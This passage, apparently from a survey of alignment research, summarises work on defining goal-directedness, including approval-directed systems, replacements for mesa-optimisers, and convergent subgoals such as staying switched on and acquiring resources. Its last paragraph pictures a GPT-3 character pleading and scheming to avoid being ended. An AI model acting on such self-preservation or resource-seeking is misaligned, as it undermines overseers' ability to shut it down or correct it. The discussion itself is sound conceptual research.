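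*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* later suggested relying less on human intuitions. It proposed watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, an approach inspired by biologists' study of organisms.

In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi started from the uses of a definition. He wrote that he had been wrong to resist this approach and credited Wentworth with pressing him to adopt it. One of his four applications was approval-directed systems, which do what a person would approve of and which he thought should count as less goal-directed than pure maximisers. Another was to replace the perfectly optimal agents of AI theory, which nobody will build soon, with agents that are merely competent. He also wanted a concept to replace Hubinger's mesa-optimisers, because he expected some dangerous systems to have no explicit objective and do no internal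 search.

The remaining application was convergent subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Shimi proposed that only highly goal-directed systems should be able to have them. This condition separates GPT-3 from its characters more sharply than the five tests do. A character may beg the user not to end the conversation and plan cleverly to prevent it, but GPT-3 will generate that character's death if that is the more probable continuation.
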